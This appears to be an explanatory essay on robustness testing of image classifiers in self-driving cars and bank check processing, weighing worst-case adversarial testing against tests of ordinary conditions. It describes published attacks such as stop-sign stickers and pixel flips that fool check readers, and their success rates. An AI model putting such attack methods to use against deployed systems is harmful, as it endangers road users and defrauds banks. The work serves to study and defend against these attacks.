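# Image classifiers in self-driving cars and check processing: what robustness testing should demand

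## How cars read stop signs and banks read check amounts

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one of a fixed set of labels, such as "stop sign" or "7". Many new cars use classifiers to recognize road signs, and banks have used them since the 1990s to read the amounts on checks. Both usually work, but researchers have made both kinds of system misread inputs that a person reads easily, for instance by putting stickers on a sign or changing a few pixels in the image of a check. They cite these results when they call for robustness testing before deployment. Robustness is the extent to which a system keeps giving the right answer when its input changes in ways that should not matter.

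People who support robustness testing disagree about what it should include. Some want tests with deliberate attacks, some want tests with rain and faded paint, some want mathematical proof, and some want evidence about the whole car or payment process. Much of the disagreement is about what happens after the classifier produces a label, because in both sectors a wrong label passes through many other steps before it can cause harm.

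### From camera frame to brakes

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the part of a vehicle's software that finds and identifies road signs in camera images. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found evidence of TSR at thirteen or more.

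A detector, a neural network trained on labeled pictures, scans a single camera frame and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The software drops boxes with low scores. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, find and label objects in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions of interest and then label them, which takes longer but tends to be more accurate. A detector does more than a classifier because it has to find the sign as well as name it, and there can be hundreds of possible names. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million sign images in 454 categories. They also note that models with high benchmark accuracy often do much worse on signs from another region.

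How reliably a detector finds a stop sign depends heavily on distance. In a simple camera model, a sign of width L at distance D has a width of fL/D in the image, where f is the focal length, so halving the distance to the sign doubles its width in the image. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed an ordinary stop sign from the road and ran several detectors on the video. YOLO v2, an old detector, found the sign in every frame at 5 to 10 meters, in 71.3% of frames at 10 to 15 meters, in 31.3% at 15 to 20 meters, and in none at 20 to 25 meters. Its successor, YOLO v3, found the sign in every frame out to 20 meters and in 80.1% of frames at 20 to 25 meters. The rest of the car therefore receives intermittent detections that become more consistent as the car approaches.

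A tracker links the boxes in successive frames into one stable object. It typically opens a track after the detector has found the object in H consecutive frames and deletes it after the detector has missed the object in R consecutive frames. For their 2023 simulations, Wang and colleagues took H = 4 and R = 6 from Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and H = 3 and R = 5 from the open-source Autoware.AI. They took a third setting, H = 4 and R = 40, from a research design. At 20 frames per second and 30 mph (13.4 meters per second), a car covers 2.7 meters in four frames, 4 meters in six, and about 27 meters in forty. A brief flicker in the detector's output therefore doesn't affect the software that relies on the tracker, and with R = 40 even two seconds of missed detections may not. Some production cars also keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its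 position, which the researchers who discovered this design call spatial memorization.

Many systems also hold a map, and here designs differ most.

- Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo (2020) described maps that already contain the stop signs of an area before its cars start work there. The cars compare live sensor data with the map, and when the two disagree they can reroute and share the change with the rest of the fleet. The company's Waymo website still describes mapping stop signs in advance and matching the map with live data.
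- Tesla relies on cameras first. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a chapter of the Model S owner's manual, describes map data as a way to improve accuracy. It also warns that even the latest map lacks some signs, so the car may ignore an intersection that a tree or a large vehicle hides from the cameras.
- Autoware, the open-source project, takes the stop line itself from the map, as Autoware's *Stop Line* documentation explains. The mapping rules of Autoware add that this module uses only those lines that the map ties to a recorded stop sign.

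A sticker on a mapped sign would not change the output of that Autoware module, but the module would also miss a new stop sign that nobody has added to the map yet. The Tesla design relies far more on the camera.

In the last stage, planning and braking, the Autoware module places a stop point a short margin before the line, sets the planned speed beyond that point to zero, and releases the car after it has stood still for a set time. The car can stop there only if the system detects the sign early enough. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs v²/2a to stop. From 30 mph, that is about 15 meters under hard braking (6 m/s²) and about 26 meters under gentle braking (3.4 m/s²). From 35 mph, it is roughly 20 and 36 meters. A detection inside the braking distance comes too late, however high its confidence score. By this arithmetic, a car relying only on a camera and YOLO v2 could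 not stop gently from 30 mph, even for a clean sign.

*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) shows, in the driving simulator CARLA, that a car can run a stop sign even when detection does not fail completely. The simulated car stopped where it should at an ordinary stop sign. When the patterns on the sign were altered, detection got worse, and the car started braking late and passed the sign.

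### From check image to payment

A check gives its amount in digits, called the courtesy amount, and in words, called the legal amount because the words prevail in law when the two conflict. This rule is in section 3-114 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for American states, and appears in the Iowa Code's *Contradictory terms of instrument* (2026).

Reading a check amount begins with an image from a scanner or the customer's phone, which software converts to pure black and white. If each pixel has a gray value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the simplest rule turns every value below 128 black and every other value white. This discards all shading, so a dark stain and a pen stroke become the same black. Banks convert the images because they exchange them with one another, and ANSI's *TIFF Image Format for Image Exchange* (2014), an American standard for that exchange, covers only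 black-and-white images. According to an undated guide on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, the Federal Reserve accepts only black-and-white images at 200 to 240 dots per inch. The Federal Reserve also checks each image for skew, torn corners, brightness and similar faults, and charges failed images back to the depositor.

The software then has to locate the two amounts. This is fairly easy on personal checks, where the fields sit in standard places, but the handwriting is hard to read. Business checks are easier to read because their print is clear, but the amounts are harder to find because layouts vary and the date, the check number or a "not to exceed" sum can look like the amount.

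Separate models read the two fields. Tungsten Automation's *A2iA CheckReader*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes courtesy and legal amount recognition as independent processes, which lets the product detect mismatches in real time. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) describes the same arrangement and adds a confidence test. If one model reads "100" and the other reads "one hundred", both with enough confidence, the check goes through. If the readings differ, or either confidence is too low, the system flags the check for a person to review.

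A classic example of the confidence test is the check reader that Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner presented in 1998. For simplicity and speed, it read only the courtesy amount. It picked out candidate fields and divided the ink in each into possible characters in many ways. A neural network called LeNet-5 then scored every piece against 95 printable characters and a class for rubbish. The program used a grammar of valid amounts to remove impossible strings, then chose the string with the best total score as its reading. Because it kept the alternatives until the end, it could use context to correct its reading of a badly written digit. Finally, it estimated the probability that its reading was right and rejected the check if that estimate fell below a threshold.

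For the bank, a check reader was worth buying once it read 50% of checks correctly, misread 1% and rejected the other 49%, leaving them to human operators. On 646 machine-printed business checks, the 1998 system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had the same 1% error rate on those checks but read only 68% correctly and rejected 31%.

That 1% is a share of all checks, including those that a person ended up reading. The error rate among accepted checks is higher:

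errors among accepted checks = E / (1 − R)

where E is the share misread and R the reject rate, meaning the share that the system declines to decide. For the 1998 reader this gives 1 / 83, or about 1.2%. For its predecessor it gives about 1.4%, and for the bank's minimum about 2%. In counts, the test comes to roughly 530 checks read correctly, 110 rejected and six misread.

Raising the threshold reduces misreadings but increases rejections. If a clerk's look at a check costs c and a misreading costs m on average, accepting a reading with probability p of being right pays off when (1 − p)m < c, or p > 1 − c/m. If the clerk costs 10 cents per check and a misreading costs $10, the bank should accept only readings above 99% confidence. This rule generously assumes that the clerk makes no mistakes. In *Industrial bank check processing*, Gorski, Anisimov and Augustin (2001) described an earlier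 version of the A2iA reader, which then processed over 10 million documents a day. They gave its misread rate as about 1%, which they called equal to a human operator's, and said it read between 65% and 85% of documents.

The rule also relies on the confidence score being accurate. A bank can test this against past results for ordinary checks, but those results may be no guide to the score's accuracy on deliberately altered images.

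### When a classifier changes its answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it but a person still reads it correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier receives a black-and-white image of a handwritten 4, made of 784 pixels, and outputs a confidence of 0.90 for "4" and 0.08 for "9". An attacker tries flipping each pixel in turn and keeps the flip that lowers the score for "4" the most, which changes the two scores to 0.70 and 0.27. A second round changes them to 0.46 and 0.51, and because the classifier chooses the label with the highest score, it now outputs "9". Two pixels have changed, and a person still sees a 4 with a speck or two on it.

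Balkanski and colleagues used this procedure on a real digit classifier with 99% accuracy. They took 100 digits that the classifier had read correctly, ten of each kind, and flipped pixels one at a time. For 80% of the images, flipping seven or fewer pixels, less than 1% of the total, changed the label. Their refined version flips only pixels on the edge between black and white, where a change looks like an uneven pen stroke. It needs slightly more flips but is harder to notice. It also fooled commercial check readers on a minority of the checks they tried.

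Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. In the digit experiment, 20% of the attacked images kept their label at seven flips. The classifier was right on 99% of digits before the attack, so its robust accuracy is about 0.99 × 0.20, or 20%. This figure means little unless the attack is known, since a limit of three flips would give a higher number and a better search with the same seven flips might give a lower one. A measured robust accuracy is therefore at best an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the strongest possible attack.

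Robustness testing therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In the digit experiment, the attacker wants any wrong label, sees the classifier's confidence scores but not its internals, and may flip a limited number of pixels. This is a black-box attack, one that uses only the model's outputs or a substitute model, without access to the model's internals. An attack that also uses the internals is a white-box attack, which is usually easier.

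For cars, Wang and colleagues set out a different threat model in their 2024 work on commercial sign recognition. Their attacker wants a real sign to go unrecognized, can put stickers on it, and knows nothing about the car's software. The attacker designs the stickers on a publicly available model and then tries them on the car. This kind of black-box attack is called a transfer attack. It doesn't require thousands of queries to the car, but the attacker can't be sure beforehand that it will work.

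### Misses, false detections and wrong labels

A system can miss something, detect something that is not there, or detect the right thing and misread it. The consequences of these errors differ between driving and check processing.

| Error | In a car | In a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Miss: the system does not find an object that is there | The car may drive through a stop sign | The check goes to a clerk, which costs time |
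| False detection: the system finds an object that is not there | The car may brake for no reason, and the car behind may hit it | The system may take a date or check number for the amount |
| Wrong label: the system finds the object and misidentifies it | The car may treat a stop sign as another sign, or adopt the wrong speed limit | The bank may credit or debit the wrong sum |

Attacks on sign recognition mostly aim to cause one of two errors. A hiding attack makes a car miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that does not exist. Both errors also happen without an attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) mentions stop signs that blow over in the wind, intersections that lack the sign they should have, and pedestrians in shirts with road signs printed on them. It argues that designers have to build cars that cope with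 sign detection errors even if no one attacks them.

Extra sensors help cars cope with some camera errors. Waymo (2021) gives the example of a stop sign in the camera image that is really a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on the back of a bus. Lidar, which measures distance with light, can help show that the sign isn't real. It helps more with false detections than with misses, because ruling out a flat octagon is easier than finding a sign the camera missed. Tesla warns drivers that its system may wrongly detect a stop sign and slow the car unexpectedly, and that stopping at a green light may lead to a collision, injury or death.

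A plain miss costs a bank the least of the three errors, because the check goes to human review. The expensive error is a confident wrong reading on which both amount fields agree. In a car, a miss may be the worst error, because there is no time for that kind of review. A car traveling at 30 mph, 26 meters from the stop line, will cross it in two seconds. Driver-assistance systems use the driver as the backup, and Tesla tells drivers never to depend on the feature. A driverless taxi has to rely on its map, its other sensors and cautious driving.

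A car that fails to stop can injure people. American school buses put out a stop sign while children get on and off, and in November 2026 the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The query concerns whether Waymo's 2025 software recall had worked (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). The case illustrates the hazard but isn't evidence that a classifier failed, because faulty planning can cause such a violation as easily as a misread image can.

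When a bank misreads the amount on a check, it can often correct the error, because the image of the check survives and the legal amount, written in words, determines the correct sum. In an exchange on BankersOnline, Bedsole and Burnett answered a banker whose check had $1,000 written in words and $10,000 embossed by a machine. Jim Bedsole's view was that the written amount prevails, so if someone accepted the check for $10,000, the bank would have recourse to pay only $1,000. Recourse does not guarantee repayment, since a dishonest depositor may have already emptied the account, but the loss is financial, and a bank can insure against it or set aside reserves for it. Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill people, which applies to reading stop signs but not to reading check amounts.

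## The case for requiring resistance to deliberate attack

One view is that nobody should release a classifier that reads road signs or check amounts until testers have attacked it by searching for the inputs it handles worst. This view comes from research on adversarial examples. Most of that research is about how to test a proposed defense and doesn't propose rules for products, but its arguments apply to products too.

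### Why average accuracy is not enough

Accuracy on a test set is an average over inputs that nobody picked to fool the classifier, so it is almost no evidence of how the classifier will perform under deliberate attack. Balkanski and colleagues fooled a digit classifier by flipping a few pixels, even though it was almost always right on ordinary images.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) extends the argument to accidental failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, so they can hardly distinguish it from a system that never fails. An attacker who searches for a failure may find one. If a capable attacker tries hard and finds none, that is strong evidence that the system will not fail by chance either.

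Attacks can also take little time and money. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) documents an attack that defeated a published defense two and a half hours after the first look at the code, and describes that as a fairly normal amount of time. Once someone has designed a sticker for a road sign, printing it costs little, and it stays on the sign in view of every passing car's camera.

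Every copy of a program also has the same flaws. Human drivers rarely all misread the same sign, but a sticker that fools one car's software should, in similar conditions, fool every car that runs the same version. An attacker can buy one of those cars and study it at leisure. Attacks can also transfer to other software. Carlini and colleagues point out that an image that fools one model will often fool another with a different design and different training data.

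Attackers have an obvious motive to fool check processing, but the argument from motive is weaker for cars. The same 2019 guide says in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

### Attack testing as an optimization problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated attack testing as a problem in optimization. For each image, the tester looks for the allowed change that makes the model's error as large as possible:

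max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

- x is the original image and y is its correct label.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. They stay fixed during a test.
- δ is the change to the image, and S is the set of all changes that the attacker may make.
- L is the loss, a measure of error. It is low when the model gives the correct label with high confidence and high when the model favors another label.

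The choice of S matters most because S defines mathematically what the attacker can do. In the digit experiment, S contained every way of flipping a few pixels. In most research on color photographs, the attacker can instead change every pixel, but each by no more than a small amount ε. A common limit is 8/255, which lets each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, move up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range.

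Testers usually search S with projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss. PGD moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats. With a limit of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108 and stay there, while its neighbor goes down to 92. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals, so PGD is a white-box attack.

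No practical search covers all of S. There are about 35 quadrillion ways to flip seven pixels in a 784-pixel image, and the one-at-a-time method of Balkanski and colleagues tries only a few thousand of them. Because a search can miss successful attacks, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer can minimize the loss for that answer. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, did this to Tesseract, a widely used open-source program that turns images of text into characters. By altering a tiny fraction of the pixels, they made it output different dates, times and numbers from those on the page. An attacker would want to change a check amount in a similar way, but Song and Shmatikov had full access to the program, and nearly all their attacks were digital. Changes large enough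 to survive printing generally made Tesseract reject the image as too noisy, although one altered word still fooled it after being printed and scanned.

### The stop-sign stickers

The best-known physical attack is the stop-sign experiment that Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They wanted a classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A change worked out for one photograph would not do, because a car sees the sign from many distances and angles and probably combines several frames before it acts. They therefore searched for a single pattern that minimized the sum of three terms:

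size of the pattern + printing error + average loss for "speed limit" over many views

The views included real photographs of signs from different positions and copies that the researchers had cropped, brightened or distorted. The printing term penalized colors that a printer cannot reproduce. A mask kept the pattern on the sign, since an attacker can't control the background. To place the mask, the researchers first allowed changes anywhere on the sign and noted where they concentrated. They then repeated the search with changes confined to those areas, in shapes that resembled graffiti.

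The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. They trained the other, GTSRB-CNN, on a German collection in which they had replaced the stop signs with American ones, and it was 95.7% accurate.

The stationary tests used fifteen camera positions, from 5 to 40 feet from the sign. Five were at 5 feet, at angles from 0 to 60 degrees, and the three farthest, at 25, 30 and 40 feet, were straight ahead. For the drive-by tests, the researchers mounted a smartphone in a car, began filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove toward it at up to 20 mph, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. The table gives the share of positions or frames in which the classifier output the speed limit the attackers had chosen.

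| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | No figure |
| Black and white "abstract art" stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white "abstract art" stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

Both classifiers read the unaltered sign correctly in the comparison images, so the stickers caused the errors. The experiment showed that an adversarial example can still cause errors when it is printed and viewed by a moving camera in changing light, which many people had doubted.

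The study tested classifiers, not a car. The researchers designed the stickers with full knowledge of each classifier, and they cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it, whereas a car's software has to find the sign first. When they cropped more loosely, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, although they still produced some wrong label in 90% and 100%. The stationary images were taken from at most 40 feet (12 meters) away, which is less than the distance a car needs to stop from 30 mph, even when braking hard. Later researchers tried similar attacks on commercial cars, with much less consistent results.

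### What makes an attack test credible

A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier to resist attacks that change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range. A single gradient step left its accuracy at 95.6%. Forty steps of PGD reduced it to 93.2%, and a hundred steps, repeated from twenty random starting points, reduced it to 89.3%. The model and the limit on pixel changes were the same each time, so reporting "95.6% robust accuracy" from the weakest attack alone would have been misleading.

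A credible test therefore begins with a precise threat model. According to Carlini and colleagues, a claim of robustness without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For a stop sign, the threat model might allow stickers on a tenth of the sign's face and require the attack to work from 10 to 60 meters away. For a check, it might allow pen marks inside the amount fields if they survive conversion to black and white.

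The threat model should also assume a well-informed attacker. Security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works, because designs leak and a secret design is hard to replace. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends assuming, at a minimum, that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

The tester then has to adapt the attack to the defense. One published defense, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a neural network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the output jump, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow. Images that fool the model may still exist, and an attack that uses only the model's outputs may find them. Researchers call this problem gradient masking, and a tester who runs only standard PGD will mistake it for robustness.

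Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* how common such mistakes were. They chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences, including k-Winners-Take-All, and defeated all of them, often cutting accuracy to that of an undefended model. Nearly all the original papers had reported adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack designed for a different defense. The designers of twelve of the defenses acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't respond. No single attack would have defeated all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This is a problem for a regulator who wants one fixed test for every product.

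Automation has advanced since then. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 working implementations of defenses from research papers and had AI agents try to break them. In the conference version, published in July 2025, the best combination of agents broke 37% of the defenses. The strongest single model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30%, against 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. Newer models would probably do better. This progress reduces the work needed both to test defenses thoroughly and to attack them.

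Testers should also use several different kinds of attack and count an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attack fools images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another fools images 21 to 50. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but counting both gives the correct figure of 50%. How testers measure the size of a change also matters. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents an automated testing tool, argues for using several measures, because a model that resists tiny changes to many pixels may fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot.

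Finally, a test report should state how large the attacker's changes were, how many steps the attack ran, and how many queries it made. It should also show how accuracy falls as these numbers increase. With unlimited changes, every attack should succeed, since the attacker could turn the whole image gray. If accuracy stays high in that case, the attack is faulty. A white-box attack is also faulty if a black-box attack does better.

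### Training against attacks, and its cost

The most successful defense so far, adversarial training, builds the attack into training. In the notation above, it solves

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner part is the attack, and the outer part adjusts the parameters so that even the attacked images produce a low loss. For each batch of training images, the program attacks every image with PGD, then updates the model on the attacked versions with their correct labels. It has to redo the attack for every batch because each update changes the model. With seven PGD steps, as Mądry and colleagues used for color photographs, each update requires seven extra gradient computations.

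Their results in 2017 were uneven. The digit classifier reached 98.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried on it directly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten categories, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under an attack with a limit of 8/255. The same network with ordinary training had reached 95.2% on unaltered images. Small networks did worst, and some learned nothing when trained against PGD and gave every image the same label.

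The current figures are better, but still low for a safety requirement. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model on each of three benchmarks as of July 2026. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories, and ImageNet, which contains larger photographs, has 1,000.

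| Benchmark | Limit per pixel | Best ordinary model, no attack | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so an adaptive attack might lower these numbers. A rule that demanded 99% robust accuracy at these limits would exclude every model on the list. Road signs and digits are simpler than ImageNet photographs, and the 2017 digit result suggests such a rule would be easier to meet for check amounts than for street scenes.

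Part of the accuracy gap between ordinary and robust models comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images from CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on those from ImageNet. Developers can choose how much of this accuracy to give up. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, varied how much weight training gave to robustness in two networks. In both, more weight raised accuracy under attack and lowered it on ordinary images.

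Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Take the CIFAR-10 figures in the table and assume that an undefended model misreads every attacked image. The robust model loses 5.9 points on ordinary images and gains 75.3 on attacked ones, so it makes fewer errors overall only if the share q of attacked inputs satisfies

75.3q > 5.9(1 − q)

which means that q must exceed about 7%. No road has that many doctored signs. If an error under attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about one input in 1,300. Supporters of attack testing therefore need to argue that errors under attack are much more harmful, or that a robust model also copes better with accidents. For a car, an ordinary misreading of a stop sign can be just as deadly as a malicious one, which makes the first argument hard to sustain.

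Adversarial training also protects a classifier mainly against the kinds of changes used in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the method as still holding up against attack, but notes that it becomes impractical for large models and that resistance to one threat model does not carry over to others. A sign classifier trained to resist faint changes across the whole image may have no protection against a few bold stickers.

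### What a passed test proves

Critics object that passing an attack test shows only that those particular attackers failed, and past results support this objection. Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis had shown to be ineffective by 2025, most of which had looked good in their designers' own tests. Mądry and colleagues admit that nobody can be certain that an attack has found the worst input.

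Supporters accept that no list of failed attacks can establish robustness, which Carlini and colleagues call a "negative goal" because it requires that no attack works. They answer that some failed attacks are much more informative than others. If testers fail even though they know everything about the model, have unlimited queries and design new attacks for it, that is evidence that real attackers who know less would fail too. Publishing the model and code lets other people try to break it. Adversarial training earned its reputation this way, after Mądry and colleagues released their models as a public challenge, and the method has outlasted most of its rivals. Testing can also prove that a flaw exists, since that takes only one successful attack. Mathematical proof would give a firmer answer for specified images and limits on how much they are changed, but so far it covers only very small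 changes.

This reply is convincing for changes inside the set S that the testers chose, but it does not help with changes outside S, as Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They tested four ImageNet models with robust accuracies between 42% and 62%. Using an image generator, they created 1,008 pictures that each made two of the models confidently disagree, for example about whether the picture showed a lion or a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The models matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched those choices about 86% of the time.

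One of the two models had to be wrong on every picture, so the average over all four was bound to be 50%, which makes the models look worse than they are. A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Although these models had been trained to resist small changes to photographs, they still classified unfamiliar pictures differently from people.

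Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that a model that resists small pixel changes may still fail against realistic attacks. They added that a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. Much of the case for attack testing depends on this second claim, which is open to dispute for cars because an attacker can put stickers on a sign but cannot change the pixels directly.

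## The case for testing ordinary conditions and likely attackers first

Other researchers think testers should begin with the conditions and attackers that a system is likely to meet, and leave elaborate attacks for later. They would test a classifier on a stop sign partly hidden by a branch, or a check written in pale ink, before testing it on optimized stickers. They accept that stickers can fool a classifier, but doubt that anyone who wanted to cause an error would bother to make them.

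### Easier ways to make a car miss a sign

Justin Gilmer and four colleagues, most of them at Google, made this argument in 2018 in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They reviewed research on defenses against small changes to images and found that well over fifty papers followed roughly the same rules. The attacker receives a random image, may change it only slightly, and wins if the classifier gives the wrong label. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice and found none.

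Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who streams a stolen broadcast can crop the picture heavily to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer can design an image from scratch as long as it carries the advertisement. An attacker at an intersection can put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. None of these requires knowledge of machine learning, and knocking the sign down works in any light and from any angle. Adversarial stickers take expertise to design and may not work on the car's software.

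The paper casts just as much doubt on the doctored-check scenario. Forgers already steal money without fooling any software, and a bank may reverse a payment sooner if a teller sees that the amount paid differs from the amount in the image.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Defenses that lower accuracy on such images make this attack easier. In the July 2026 figures for CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model misclassifies 0.5% of unaltered images and the most robust model misclassifies 6.4%. An attacker submitting random images would therefore need about 200 tries on average to fool the first model and about 16 to fool the second.

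The comparison with a bag is weaker than it looks, because a covered or fallen sign affects human drivers too, so someone will probably report it. A sign with stickers still looks like a stop sign to people and may stay up for months, affecting only the cars whose software it fools. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny, but they treat this as an advantage for the attacker, not a requirement. Their point about expertise has also weakened since 2018, because AI agents can now help design an attack.

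### What security staff see

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence that criminals use the methods in the research literature. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are web pages that imitate a company's site to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers, including one that identifies logos. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that could be adversarial examples. The other 4,500 were unlike the detector's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

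The 100 suspicious pages relied on simple tricks that don't require computing a gradient, and some pages combined several. The researchers counted 25 pages that altered the style of the company's name, 23 with a blurred logo, 20 with cropping and 16 that left the name out.

The finding supports testing ordinary conditions first, since about 98% of the pages the researchers reviewed were unfamiliar and not manipulated. It is weaker evidence about attackers. The sample contained only pages that made the detector uncertain, so an attack that made it confidently wrong would never have reached the analysts. The researchers also could not tell for certain whether a given page came from guesswork or an optimization program. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

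The paper also cites surveys in which companies gave such attacks low priority. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most participants did not know how to answer questions about attacks on their models, and a 2022 interview study concluded that most developers did not understand enough to secure their models. Companies may therefore give these attacks low priority out of inexperience as much as from a considered judgment of the risk.

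Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include the resources an attacker needs, and they argue that researchers measure these badly. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, and four teams fully succeeded. The winners, a team of two, made only 320 queries but didn't finish until the last day of the 42-day contest. The third-place entrant, working alone, made 608 queries and finished by day 12. Counting only queries makes the winners' attack look easier, even though it took longer.

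*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats this argument for software that detects network intrusions, on the grounds that outsiders cannot see such a model's gradients and cannot easily query it. This reasoning fits a bank's check reader better than a car, because anyone can buy a car. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves list openpilot, a driving program, among systems with public source code.

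### Graded tests for signs and checks

A graded test adds one condition to an image in steps and records how accuracy falls. For road signs, the tester might add glare, blur, rain, dirt, fading or an obstruction that hides 10%, 20% or 30% of the sign. Several such collections exist. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) mentions MNIST-C, which has fifteen kinds of change to handwritten digits, and similar sets for traffic signs and driving scenes. Most grade each change from 1 to 5.

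Results need a separate figure for each condition, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier reads 99% of signs in clear weather, 95% in rain and 70% in low sun, and that these conditions make up 90%, 8% and 2% of driving. Its overall accuracy is

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.08 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 98.1%

although it misreads three signs in ten when the sun is low. A tracker can smooth over a brief flicker, but glare may last for the whole approach to an intersection. A test that sets a minimum for each condition would catch this failure, and one that sets only an overall minimum might not.

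Checks vary in the pen, the handwriting, the printed background and the way the customer or bank captures the image. Conversion to black and white makes some of these variations much worse. If the cutoff is a gray value of 128, a pen stroke at 100 on paper at 220 comes out clearly, but paler ink at 140 turns white and disappears. If a phone's shadow halves every value, the paper drops to 110 and turns black along with the ink. Tests of ink and lighting therefore have to alter the image before conversion, because conversion discards the gray values.

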